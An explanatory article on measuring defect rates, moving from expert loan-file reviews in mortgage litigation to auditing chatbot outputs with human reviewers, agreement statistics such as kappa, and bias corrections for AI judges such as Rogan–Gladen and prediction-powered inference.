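Missing documents caused many of the disputes between Walzak and Griggs. Walzak counted 208 files with no form showing that Flagstar had phoned the borrower's employer, and she assumed nobody had called unless she found evidence of a call. Griggs treated a missing document as curable if Flagstar produced it later, sometimes from the file of a different loan.

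Griggs also excused loans because of later events. If a borrower overstated his income but kept up his payments for long enough, Griggs called the misstatement immaterial. (Rakoff's opinion gives the period as three years in one place and twelve months in others.) If a life event seemed to explain a default, Griggs did not rate the loan. One of these borrowers claimed to earn $16,790 a month as president of a financial company, but his credit report showed he worked for the Detroit police.

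Later payments are weak evidence that a loan was sound. The contract covered any breach that materially raised Assured's risk of loss, and a breach can raise that risk even if no loss follows. Similarly, a chatbot answer that tells someone to combine two dangerous drugs is defective even if that person ignores it.

Walzak's own process had serious faults. Her written protocol described the standard in half a page, and she went through it with her team in a one-hour call. The reviewers then answered 106 yes-or-no questions about each loan, and many of the questions overlapped. One inflated income could produce a "no" on income, another on the debt-to-income ratio and a third on compliance with the lending rules. Griggs checked 1,280 allegations and dismissed more than half as duplicates. The last question was whether the defects did "not materially and adversely affect" Assured, so a reviewer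 had to answer "no" to record a serious problem.

The duplicates did not inflate the defect rate, because Walzak judged each loan as a whole rather than counting the "no" answers. Her records were a bigger weakness. Jeffrey Nielsen, another Flagstar expert, looked at 120 files in which she had called the income unreasonable. In up to 90 of them, the reviewers' answer on the form contradicted the comment beside it, which came from a separate fraud-checking firm. Walzak reported fraud in 14% of one sample and 19.75% of the other, but Nielsen found a rate of only about 1% using the answers to the form's fraud questions.

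### Why the judge credited a flawed review

Rakoff read many of the loan files himself and concluded that Walzak was "right on target" about many of them. He noted that Griggs could not convincingly defend his conclusions on specific files. Inconsistencies among Walzak's assistants mattered less to him because she had made the final decision on every loan they flagged.

His best reason was that Griggs had applied the wrong tests. Once Rakoff ruled out later payments and life events as excuses, most of Griggs's rebuttal no longer held. Griggs had also never examined the other 480 loans.

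Rakoff's own reading is weaker support for a number as exact as 606, because his opinion does not describe a random selection of files and Walzak's team had already marked the problems in the files he read. His reading shows that many of the defects were real, but not how many. Walzak's personal check was quick. She had four weeks for 610 flagged files, or about 16 minutes each if she did nothing else for 20 working days. She could not remember ever disagreeing with her reviewers.

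Rakoff discounted her rate "to some small degree" but gave no figure of his own, because a somewhat lower rate would not have changed what Flagstar owed. An auditor who has to publish a rate can't leave the discount unquantified.

### From 77% to 51.5% in MBIA v. Credit Suisse

In another suit, a judge did go through the disputed loans one by one. MBIA had insured bonds backed by 15,615 second mortgages, worth nearly $900 million, which Credit Suisse had put into a trust. MBIA's expert, Steven Butler, reviewed a sample of 400 and called 311 of them materially defective. He later withdrew two, leaving 309, or 77.25%. The trial judge, Schecter (2020), in *MBIA Ins. Corp. v Credit Suisse Sec. LLC*, ruled on all 311:

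| What happened to the 400 loans | Number |
|---|---|
| Butler found no material defect | 89 |
| Butler withdrew his finding | 2 |
| Schecter rejected his finding | 103 |
| Schecter accepted his finding | 206 |

That made the defect rate 51.5%. The margin of sampling error is about five points, while Schecter's rulings had moved the rate by nearly 26 points.

For each loan, she first checked whether Butler had shown a broken promise, then whether it significantly increased the risk of loss. If it seemed to, she read the response from Credit Suisse's expert, Christopher Gething, and Butler's reply. She often found Gething unconvincing, but she still rejected a third of Butler's findings, all of which she would have accepted if she had simply sided with the more credible expert.

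Many of the disputed loans involved the debt-to-income ratio, which the lending rules usually capped at 50%. Schecter treated a ratio ten or more percentage points over the cap as clearly material and one less than five points over as immaterial, and she decided the few in between case by case. One waitress had claimed double her real income, and her true ratio was over 92% instead of the stated 42%. Another borrower's ratio was 46.62% against a cap of 45%, which Schecter did not think made the loan significantly riskier.

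She also held that a missing paper does not usually make a loan riskier by itself, because borrowers default when they lack money. A file could still fail if so many essential papers were missing that no underwriter could have judged the loan. Walzak had been stricter and counted significant missing papers as material unless something else in the file made up for them. If Rakoff had rejected a third of Walzak's findings, as Schecter did with Butler's, the combined rate in *Flagstar* would have dropped from 76% to about 50%.

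Schecter's figure may still be too low. Neither she nor Gething reviewed the 89 loans that Butler had passed, and Butler said he had overlooked some defects to be conservative. If a tenth of the 89 were materially defective, the true rate in the sample would be about 54%.

Credit Suisse objected that MBIA should have sampled only the loans it had given notice of. Schecter answered that MBIA's general warning covered the whole pool, but DiFiore's 2022 ruling on notice has since weakened that reasoning. Credit Suisse also argued that extrapolation can't identify particular bad loans, but the *Ambac* decision had already allowed sampling despite that limitation. Cowan had drawn this sample too, and Schecter did not examine his method because nobody challenged it.

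Credit Suisse also argued that the defective loans had not defaulted more often than the sound ones. Its expert, Steven Grenadier, based this on a *regression*, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. If he was right, Butler's standard was a poor guide to risk. But Grenadier treated all 309 loans on Butler's list as defective, including the 103 that Schecter cleared. He treated the other 91 as sound, though nobody had established that they were.

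Mislabelled groups can hide a real difference. Suppose that truly defective loans default 60% of the time and sound ones 40%. If 206 of the 309 loans and 27 of the 91 are defective, the two groups will default at about 53% and 46%. The 20-point gap has shrunk to seven points, and groups of this size can differ by nearly 12 points through chance alone. Comparing verdicts with outcomes is a good way to test a standard, but only after someone has settled the verdicts.

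### Defining a material defect before the review

Most of these arguments were about questions that the parties could have answered before anyone opened a file. An auditor of a medical chatbot faces much the same questions:

| Question | What the judges decided about loans | A possible rule for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How bad must a fault be? | It must significantly raise the risk of loss | It could injure someone who followed the answer |
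| Do later events matter? | No, a borrower's payments don't excuse a bad loan | No, the answer fails even if the user ignored it |
| What if information is missing? | A missing paper alone is usually immaterial | The reviewer marks the answer "cannot judge" |
| Do small faults add up? | They can, though Schecter counted them together only in close cases | Three minor errors about one medicine count as a major one |
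| What is the comparison? | A prudent lender, even if most lenders were careless | A competent clinician, not a rival chatbot |

The last row comes from a promise in the *MBIA* contract that the lending had been "prudent and customary". Schecter held that these were separate requirements, so Credit Suisse could not defend a reckless loan by showing that such loans were customary in 2006.

Each rule needs an example of an answer that barely passes and one that barely fails, perhaps because it leaves out a warning. Reviewers rarely need help with obvious failures, such as an answer that recommends a fatal dose. A good way to find borderline cases is to have all the reviewers assess the same 50 outputs, discuss the ones they disagree on and rewrite the standard. The auditor should then freeze the wording and leave those 50 outputs out of the final sample.

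Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a form that avoids many of Walzak's problems. It has 30 items, each with a short definition, and covers five aspects of a chatbot's behavior, such as whether it notices a risk of suicide and directs the user to human help. The most serious fault decides the rating for each aspect, so duplicates can't add up. The form also separates answers with a high potential for harm from merely clumsy ones. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the same test, cutting the number of questions and arranging them in a flow helped keep agreement high.

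Settling the sample before the review also helps. When Haight (2015), in *Law Debenture Trust Company of New York v. WMC Mortgage, LLC*, refused to exclude Lipshutz's sample of 400 loans, nobody had yet re-underwritten them for the trial, so the lender had to argue about the sample without knowing whether the review's findings would favor its case.

### Two blind reviews and an adjudicator

Two people should judge each output without seeing each other's verdicts. They should not know which model wrote it or whether a filter flagged it, since either fact could sway them. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, three clinicians rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had taken part. The team checked the clinicians' agreement after every 30 conversations, in case they had begun to apply different standards.

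The second reviewer has to look at outputs that the first one passed as well as those that failed. Griggs and Gething both reviewed only the loans that the other side's expert had failed, so they could only lower the estimated defect rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective, a true rate of 2%, and the first reviewer catches 16 of them but also flags 20 sound ones, for an estimate of 3.6%. A perfect second reviewer who rereads only the 36 flagged outputs will lower the estimate to 1.6%, while one who rereads only the unflagged outputs will raise it to 4%.

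If rereading every output is impractical, a second reviewer can reread all the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest. These two strata are reread at different rates, so the results need weights. If the second reviewer rereads 200 of the 964 unflagged outputs, each missed defect found there represents about 4.8 missed defects among all 964.

An *adjudicator* then decides the cases where the reviewers disagree. This person should not work for either side or know who gave which verdict, and should cite the part of the standard that supports each decision. The adjudicator should also read a random sample of the outputs where the reviewers agreed, because two people can make the same mistake.

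Bentley and colleagues used a majority vote of the three clinicians instead. This works well when a third review is easy to get, though a vote doesn't record a reason that could be used to improve the standard. One of the three was always a psychologist, who was outvoted in only seven of 450 ratings, so the psychologist's ratings alone would have given nearly the same results.

The auditor should keep every original verdict and publish the rate both before and after adjudication. In *MBIA*, those figures are 77.25% and 51.5%. Readers who see only the rate after adjudication can't tell how much it depends on the person who settled the disputes.

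### Why 98% agreement can be poor

Reviewers who check rare defects agree most of the time simply because nearly everything is sound. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. It compares the reviewers' actual agreement with the agreement that chance would produce if each flagged the same share of outputs at random:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 1,000 outputs:

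| | Second reviewer: defective | Second reviewer: sound |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: defective | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer: sound | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%. Each of them flags 2%. By chance, both would flag an output 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time, and both would pass one 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9608, and

κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

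If half of the outputs were defective and the reviewers still disagreed on only 20, kappa would be 0.96. The same number of disagreements lowers kappa much more when defects are rare.

The low kappa is a fair warning here, although some people treat it as a flaw in the measure. Of the 30 outputs that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only ten. Two reviewers who each flagged 20 outputs with none in common would still agree 96% of the time.

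An auditor should therefore publish the four counts in the table along with kappa. With the counts, readers can also see when reviewers report the same defect rate but disagree about which outputs are defective. Both reviewers here report a rate of 2%, but the rate after adjudication could be anywhere from 1%, if only the ten shared findings are confirmed, to 3%, if all 30 are.

Kappa depends on how common defects are, so an auditor should not compare scores from very different collections. A batch full of suspicious outputs will often give a higher kappa than ordinary traffic, even with the same reviewers and standard. Kappa also can't show which reviewer is right. For the 19 loans with two verdicts, kappa is zero because the earlier reviewers passed every one.

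### How often clinicians agree

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who had reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses about serious mental health situations agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI described this as "fair" reliability.

The figure is a raw agreement rate, not corrected for chance. If two reviewers reject similar shares of responses, they would agree at least half the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, would then be at most about 0.42 for 71% agreement and 0.54 for 77%. The actual values may be lower, but calculating them requires the share of responses each reviewer rejected, which OpenAI did not publish.

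Bentley's clinicians did better, scoring 0.77 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of reviewers. All three gave the same rating in 75% of cases, so the study describes them as disagreeing 25% of the time, but any two of them disagreed only 17% of the time. A report should state which figure it uses, since adding a fourth, equally consistent reviewer would raise the 25% figure.

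In 27.5% of the conflicting pairs, one clinician had chosen the best rating and the other the worst. This happened under favorable conditions, because the clinicians all worked for the same company. Nearly a quarter of their ratings were also "high potential for harm", far more than the share of defects in ordinary traffic.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. Reliability, measured as the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between responses, ranged from 9% to 30% depending on the scale. The psychiatrists differed most on responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least on ones about ADHD.

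Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters reached substantial agreement when judging responses to people with symptoms of psychosis. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the raters apparently were not experts, since the study leaves the use of experts to future work. Their agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but not that a psychiatrist would reach the same verdicts.

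### Mistakes and different views of harm

Some disagreements disappear once somebody points out a fact. In *Flagstar*, the fraud-checking firm estimated that a business owner could earn at most about $8,058 a month, less than the $10,016 he had claimed. But someone had entered his experience as 3.17 years, which was how long he had lived at his previous address. With the correct ten years, the estimate rose to $19,166, and his claim looked reasonable.

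Other disagreements remain even when reviewers have the same facts. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one scale rated how well a response explained the limits of an AI. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, because they gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that this colleague gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which neither reviewer thought was right.

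Jafari and colleagues call this an "irreducible normative conflict". The disagreement over which rule is better is irreducible, but either rule is easy to apply. If the standard requires a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, both psychiatrists can see whether a response contains one, whatever they think of the requirement. An auditor can have reviewers apply both rules and report a defect rate for each.

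Some of the disagreement in that study may also be due to error. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later interpret high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. If any of the psychiatrists were confused in the same way, their scores would conflict even when they agreed. Walzak's double negative created the same risk.

To separate mistakes from real differences, the auditor can return a disputed output to both reviewers, show them the relevant rule and ask for their reasons. The auditor can also slip some outputs back into the pile a few weeks later. A reviewer who reverses many verdicts is inconsistent. If two reviewers repeat their own verdicts and still disagree, they probably hold different standards.

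When many reviewers disagree about an item, this often points to a problem with the wording. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models and people disagreed mostly on texts that people also disagreed about among themselves, which suggests that the text or the instructions were ambiguous. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI models also gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

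Some differences depend on who the reviewers are. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave AI-generated images higher average harm scores than men did. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored how harmful images seemed to them on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average ranged from 0.77 to 1.2 across demographic groups. A gap that small could still change many verdicts if many images fall close to the pass mark.

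*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a majority vote can erase differences between groups of reviewers. If most women but few men find an image degrading, a panel of four men and one woman will usually pass it. For a factual question, such as whether a dose is toxic, the auditor should prefer expertise to a vote. If the question is whether people find an image degrading, the auditor should recruit enough reviewers from the groups it affects and publish a separate defect rate for each group.

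### Reporting a range of defensible rates

When a promise has more than one reasonable reading, the auditor can count the same sample under each. Suppose reviewers judge 2,000 of the hospital chatbot's answers:

| An answer is defective if it | Defective answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could injure someone who followed it | 12 | 0.6% | 0.3% to 1.0% |
| Could injure someone, or omits an essential warning | 30 | 1.5% | 1.0% to 2.1% |
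| Does either of these, or fails to mention that it comes from an AI | 160 | 8% | 7% to 9% |

If the contract sets a limit of 3%, the chatbot passes under the two narrower definitions and fails under the broadest. The hospital and the vendor can now see that they disagree only about disclaimers.

The auditor should choose the definitions before the review and identify the main one. Each definition must also be a fair reading of the promise, because otherwise either side could widen the range as much as it liked by proposing an absurd one. Griggs's payment test would not qualify, because the promise concerned the risk of loss, not whether the borrower had paid so far.

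A similar check works for cutoffs. Schecter acknowledged that people could disagree about exactly where a debt-to-income ratio becomes material, but many of the ratios were at least 20 points over the cap, so a slightly different cutoff would hardly have changed her 51.5% rate. If reviewers record how serious each fault is, an auditor can show how the rate changes with the cutoff.

The reviewers' standard often affects comparisons between models less than it affects the rates themselves. OpenAI's experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. A strict reviewer might have seen the rate fall from 40% to 20% and a lenient one from 10% to 5%, but both would report that it had halved. Such comparisons require the same people to judge both models, and they fail if the update mainly changes something that only some of those people care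 about. If a developer added an AI disclaimer to every response, Jafari's strictest psychiatrist would see a large improvement on the scale for limits, while the more lenient colleague might see hardly any.

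## Using an AI judge and checking it with human reviewers

Human reviewers are slow even when they agree on a clear standard, so an auditor may add an *AI judge*, a model that labels outputs as defective or sound. Some of its labels will be wrong, so human reviewers usually check a portion of them. The judge labels the whole population or a very large sample of it, and the reviewers label a random subset of the same outputs without seeing the judge's labels. The auditor compares the two sets of labels to see how often the judge errs and in which direction, then uses this to correct the defect rate calculated from the judge's labels.

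An auditor can't skip the correction just because the judge is nearly always right.

### A 99% accurate judge and an elevenfold error

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of defective outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound outputs that it clears. Suppose 0.1% of a million outputs are defective, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
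|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of the outputs, nearly eleven times the true defect rate, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. It classifies about 99% of outputs correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

The false flags also hide change. If an update halves the true rate to 0.05%, the judge's figure only falls from 1.09% to 1.04%.

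*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low defect rates and understates high ones. For the judge in the table, false alarms and missed defects cancel out only when 9.1% of outputs are defective. At a true rate of 50%, it would flag 45.5%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, some algebra recovers the true rate. Let p be the true defect rate and f the share of outputs that the judge flags. The flags consist of the defective outputs it catches and the sound ones it gets wrong:

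f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

f = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for p gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. In the example, the correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%.

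Unfortunately, the answer depends heavily on the specificity, which the auditor has to estimate. Here is the same calculation with slightly different values:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected defect rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity either doubles the estimated rate or makes it negative. If people check 1,000 sound outputs, the margin of error for the specificity is about 0.6 points, far too wide to tell these three rows apart. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 38,000 sound outputs, or 79 working days for one reviewer. If those outputs were drawn at random, the reviewer would hardly need the judge, because the human verdicts alone would measure the defect rate to within about 0.03 points, compared with about 0.11 for the corrected judge.

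The confidence interval therefore has to include uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues use this variance, rewritten here for defects:

variance = [ f(1 − f)/N + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and N is the number of outputs it labelled. Human reviewers checked m₁ defective outputs and m₀ sound ones. With a million judged outputs, 200 checked defects and 10,000 checked sound outputs, the estimate is 0.1% plus or minus 0.22 percentage points. About 99% of the estimate's variance comes from the specificity term, so running the judge on another ten million outputs would barely reduce the margin of error.

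Lee and colleagues tested their corrected interval, which adds small adjustments for low counts, in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates. The simulated judge labeled 90% of correct answers as correct but only 70% of incorrect answers as incorrect. An ordinary interval around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

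### How accurate a judge has to be

A valid interval can still be wider than the one the human labels would give without a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better, assuming that it can label an unlimited number of outputs for free. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition gives these minimums:

| True defect rate | Sensitivity and specificity must both exceed |
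|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 92.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |

For rare defects, the judge's error rate has to be lower than the defect rate. Few judges will be that accurate on a question where qualified people often disagree.

Lee and colleagues checked seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. Arena votes are partly a matter of taste, so some of the judges' "errors" are differences of opinion. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

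Choi and colleagues got similarly discouraging results on questions with definite answers. Eight models graded one another's multiple-choice answers, which made 56 pairs of a judge and a tested model and produced 413,562 verdicts on MMLU-Pro. The study estimated how many human labels each pair would need with the Rogan–Gladen correction, and how many would be needed if people simply labeled a random sample. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels in only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images.

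The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, which needed 31% fewer human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 would have needed four times as many, although 84% of Claude's verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

Even the estimates for the six successful pairs are optimistic, because the comparison assumes that the auditor already knows the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers to check and can find them without extra reading. When Choi and colleagues included the cost of running the judge, the break-even cost of a human label ranged from $0.09 for the best of the six pairs to $21.55 for the worst.

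### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction avoids sensitivity and specificity altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a simple rate, it amounts to what survey statisticians call the *difference estimator*:

estimate = judge's rate in all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the human sample

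A verdict counts as 1 for defective and 0 for sound. Suppose the judge flags 11.7% of a million outputs, and people label a random 1,000 of them:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears |
|---|---|---|
| Human says defective | 94 | 10 |
| Human says sound | 28 | 868 |

The judge missed ten defects and wrongly flagged 28 sound outputs, so on balance it flagged 18 too many in 1,000. The average correction is −1.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 11.7 − 1.8 = 9.9%.

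The human-reviewed sample alone gives an estimated defect rate of 10.4%. The method lowers this estimate because the judge flagged 12.2% of the sample but only 11.7% of all outputs, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many defective ones.

The variance has two parts:

variance = V(human − judge)/n + V(judge)/N

V(human − judge) is the variance of the difference between the human and judge verdicts, and n is the number of human labels. The second part is tiny when N is a million, and it is zero if the judge has labelled the whole population. In the example, the margin of error is 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone, so the 1,000 human reviews give about the same precision as 2,500 would without the judge.

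The method is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as people label a random sample of the same population. But a bad judge makes the estimate less precise. When defects are rare, the judge improves precision roughly when it disagrees with the human reviewers on fewer outputs than there are defects. If 0.1% of outputs are defective, the judge with 99% specificity is wrong about 1% of all outputs, which is far too many. The variance is then ten times as large as without a judge, so 1,000 human reviews give about as much precision as 100 would without one.

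*PPI++*, a later version, limits the damage by giving the judge a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate in all outputs − judge's rate in the human sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. For the judge with 99% specificity, the best λ is about 0.08, which makes the estimate's variance 7% lower than with human labels alone. This reduction hardly justifies running the judge. The same judge would be far more useful for dividing the outputs into flagged and unflagged strata, which in theory needs only about a sixth as many human reviews as a simple random sample.

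*PPI++* (2023) claims that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only when there are enough labels. The auditor has to estimate λ from the same few human labels, and errors in that estimate add variance. By their exact formula, the judge with 99% specificity would start to help only after about 2,400 human labels.

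The intervals can also be too narrow. In a test on protein data with only 20 trusted labels, the "95%" intervals from the usual version of PPI++ contained the true value 87% of the time, even though the predictions were good. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the human labels in half, estimating λ on each half, and applying each estimate to the other half.

Rare defects cause a worse failure because the human reviewers may find none in their sample. The estimated λ is then zero, and PPI++ gives an estimate of exactly 0% with no margin of error. In that case, the auditor should use the exact interval for the human labels.

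### Calibrating on the wrong outputs

The Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference fail in different circumstances, so the choice depends on where the human labels came from.

Suppose the true defect rate is 10% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, so it flags 11.7% of outputs. The auditor has a set built for testing judges, with 500 defective outputs and 500 sound ones, but no random sample reviewed by humans. On this set, the judge misses 50 defects and wrongly flags 15 sound outputs. Prediction-powered inference would add (50 − 15)/1,000, or 3.5 percentage points, and estimate 15.2%. This correction is wrong because half the set is defective, so it contains far more missed defects than a random sample of the same size would. Rogan–Gladen uses only the judge's accuracy within each group, 90% and 97%, and recovers the true 10%.

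Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike the alternatives, it stayed unbiased in their simulations when the calibration set and the real outputs had different defect rates.

However, this correction requires the judge to be equally accurate on both sets of outputs, and test sets often contain unusually clear examples. In the earlier example with a 0.1% defect rate, if the sound outputs in the test set are all obviously harmless, the judge might clear 99.9% of them but only 99% of the sound outputs from real use. The corrected rate would then be 1.1%, about as wrong as the raw figure. If the test set contains many borderline outputs, the measured specificity will be too low and the corrected rate could fall below zero.

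An auditor who can have people label a fresh random sample should do so and use prediction-powered inference, which makes no assumptions about the judge. Rogan–Gladen is for cases where the only human labels come from somewhere else, and even then the auditor should check its estimate against a small random sample.

### Sending some outputs to a person

The methods so far fix in advance which outputs people will read. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a procedure that decides this as results come in. It extends Wald's sequential test to choose between two possible defect rates at the lowest cost. Each output can go to the judge, to a person, or to the judge first and then a person.

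In the main simulation, the defect rate was either 10% or 20%, and the judge had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The test keeps a score of how many times likelier the evidence is at 20% than at 10%:

| New evidence | Score is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| A person finds the output defective | 2.00 |
| A person finds it sound | 0.89 |
| The judge flags it | 1.23 |
| The judge clears it | 0.92 |

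The judge's verdicts change the score less than a person's because they are less reliable. If a person confirms a flag, the score is multiplied by another 1.63, for a combined factor of 2, the same as if the person had read the output first. Checking an output that the judge cleared usually adds little, because the person will probably agree and the score will change by only 3%. Reading mostly flagged outputs doesn't bias the result here, because the test accounts for what the judge's verdict already implied. This adjustment requires knowing the judge's error rates.

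Obtaining an output cost one unit, and so did each AI verdict. With both risks of a wrong decision set at 1%, the savings depended on the price of a human review:

| Cost of a human review | Saving over the cheaper of human-only and AI-only testing |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | none |

At a cost of 10, the procedure averaged 1,093 units, compared with 1,718 for people alone and 2,021 for the judge alone. When Ham and colleagues cut both risks to 0.01%, the saving over people alone rose to 39%.

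These savings come from one simulated setting, after the team had tuned the procedure to it. A clinician's minute can easily cost more than 50 times as much as an AI verdict, and at those ratios using the judge alone did best in the simulation. In practice that is the least comfortable option, because it depends entirely on error rates that somebody has to measure first.

Ham and colleagues offer a version of their method for a judge of unknown accuracy. The judge and a person both label each output in a pilot until it contains enough defective and enough sound outputs. The method then makes the stopping rule stricter to allow for errors in the pilot's estimates of the judge's accuracy. If 0.1% of outputs are defective, people must read about 50,000 outputs to find 50 defects for the pilot. The judge from the simulation would also be nearly useless at such low rates, because it would flag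 20.06% of outputs if 0.1% were defective and 20.12% if 0.2% were.

### One judge and two models

Developers often want to compare models, and it is tempting to measure the judge's accuracy once and reuse it for each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with questions whose answers were known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave:

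| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two methods put the wrong model ahead with high confidence, and the correction made the error larger. The judge was much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. Fiedler measures this with *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies any calibration error. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval narrowly missed the true lead.

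Biology was one of the worst subjects, and its J of 0.09 was low enough that nobody should have used that judge. The math results are more worrying. J was moderate for both models, and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

Fiedler recommends that a report state whether its rates are raw or corrected, whether the models shared a calibration set and how large it was, and which sources of random variation the interval covers. It should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals. If those figures are poor, the report should make a weaker claim rather than switch to whichever method gives the most favorable result. An auditor comparing a chatbot before and after an update should have people label a fresh sample from each version.

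A judge's accuracy can also change with the prompt. In Crayton's test with questions about things that don't exist, the automatic scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses. Its false-positive rate was 2.6% (1 of 38) under one kind of prompt and 33.3% (7 of 21) under another, though the differences across all six prompts could be due to chance.

A larger test of 300 matched cases was more convincing. According to the scorer, a message expressing certainty that the model knew the answer produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. The difference was only 2.3 points under the reference labels, too small to distinguish from zero. For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried the Rogan–Gladen correction with 48 calibration responses per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

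An answer's style can also affect an AI judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), cited by Ham and colleagues, tested 11 AI safety judges and found that apologetic or wordy phrasing could change their verdicts substantially. If an update makes a chatbot apologize more, the judge might mark more of its dangerous answers as safe, and the reported defect rate would fall even though the chatbot was no safer.

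When an auditor knows which groups are likely to differ, such as languages or product versions, they can correct the judge separately for each group and weight the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and includes a stratified version for this purpose. Each group then needs its own human labels, which cancels much of the saving from using an AI judge.

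### When the judge has the same blind spots

Suppose a chatbot's answers recommend combining two drugs that are unsafe together. A judge built from the same model, or trained on much the same text, may make the same error and pass all of those answers. If the judge misses half of all defects for this reason and catches 90% of the rest, its sensitivity is 45%. Running the judge twice, or adding a second judge from the same family, won't reveal the problem.

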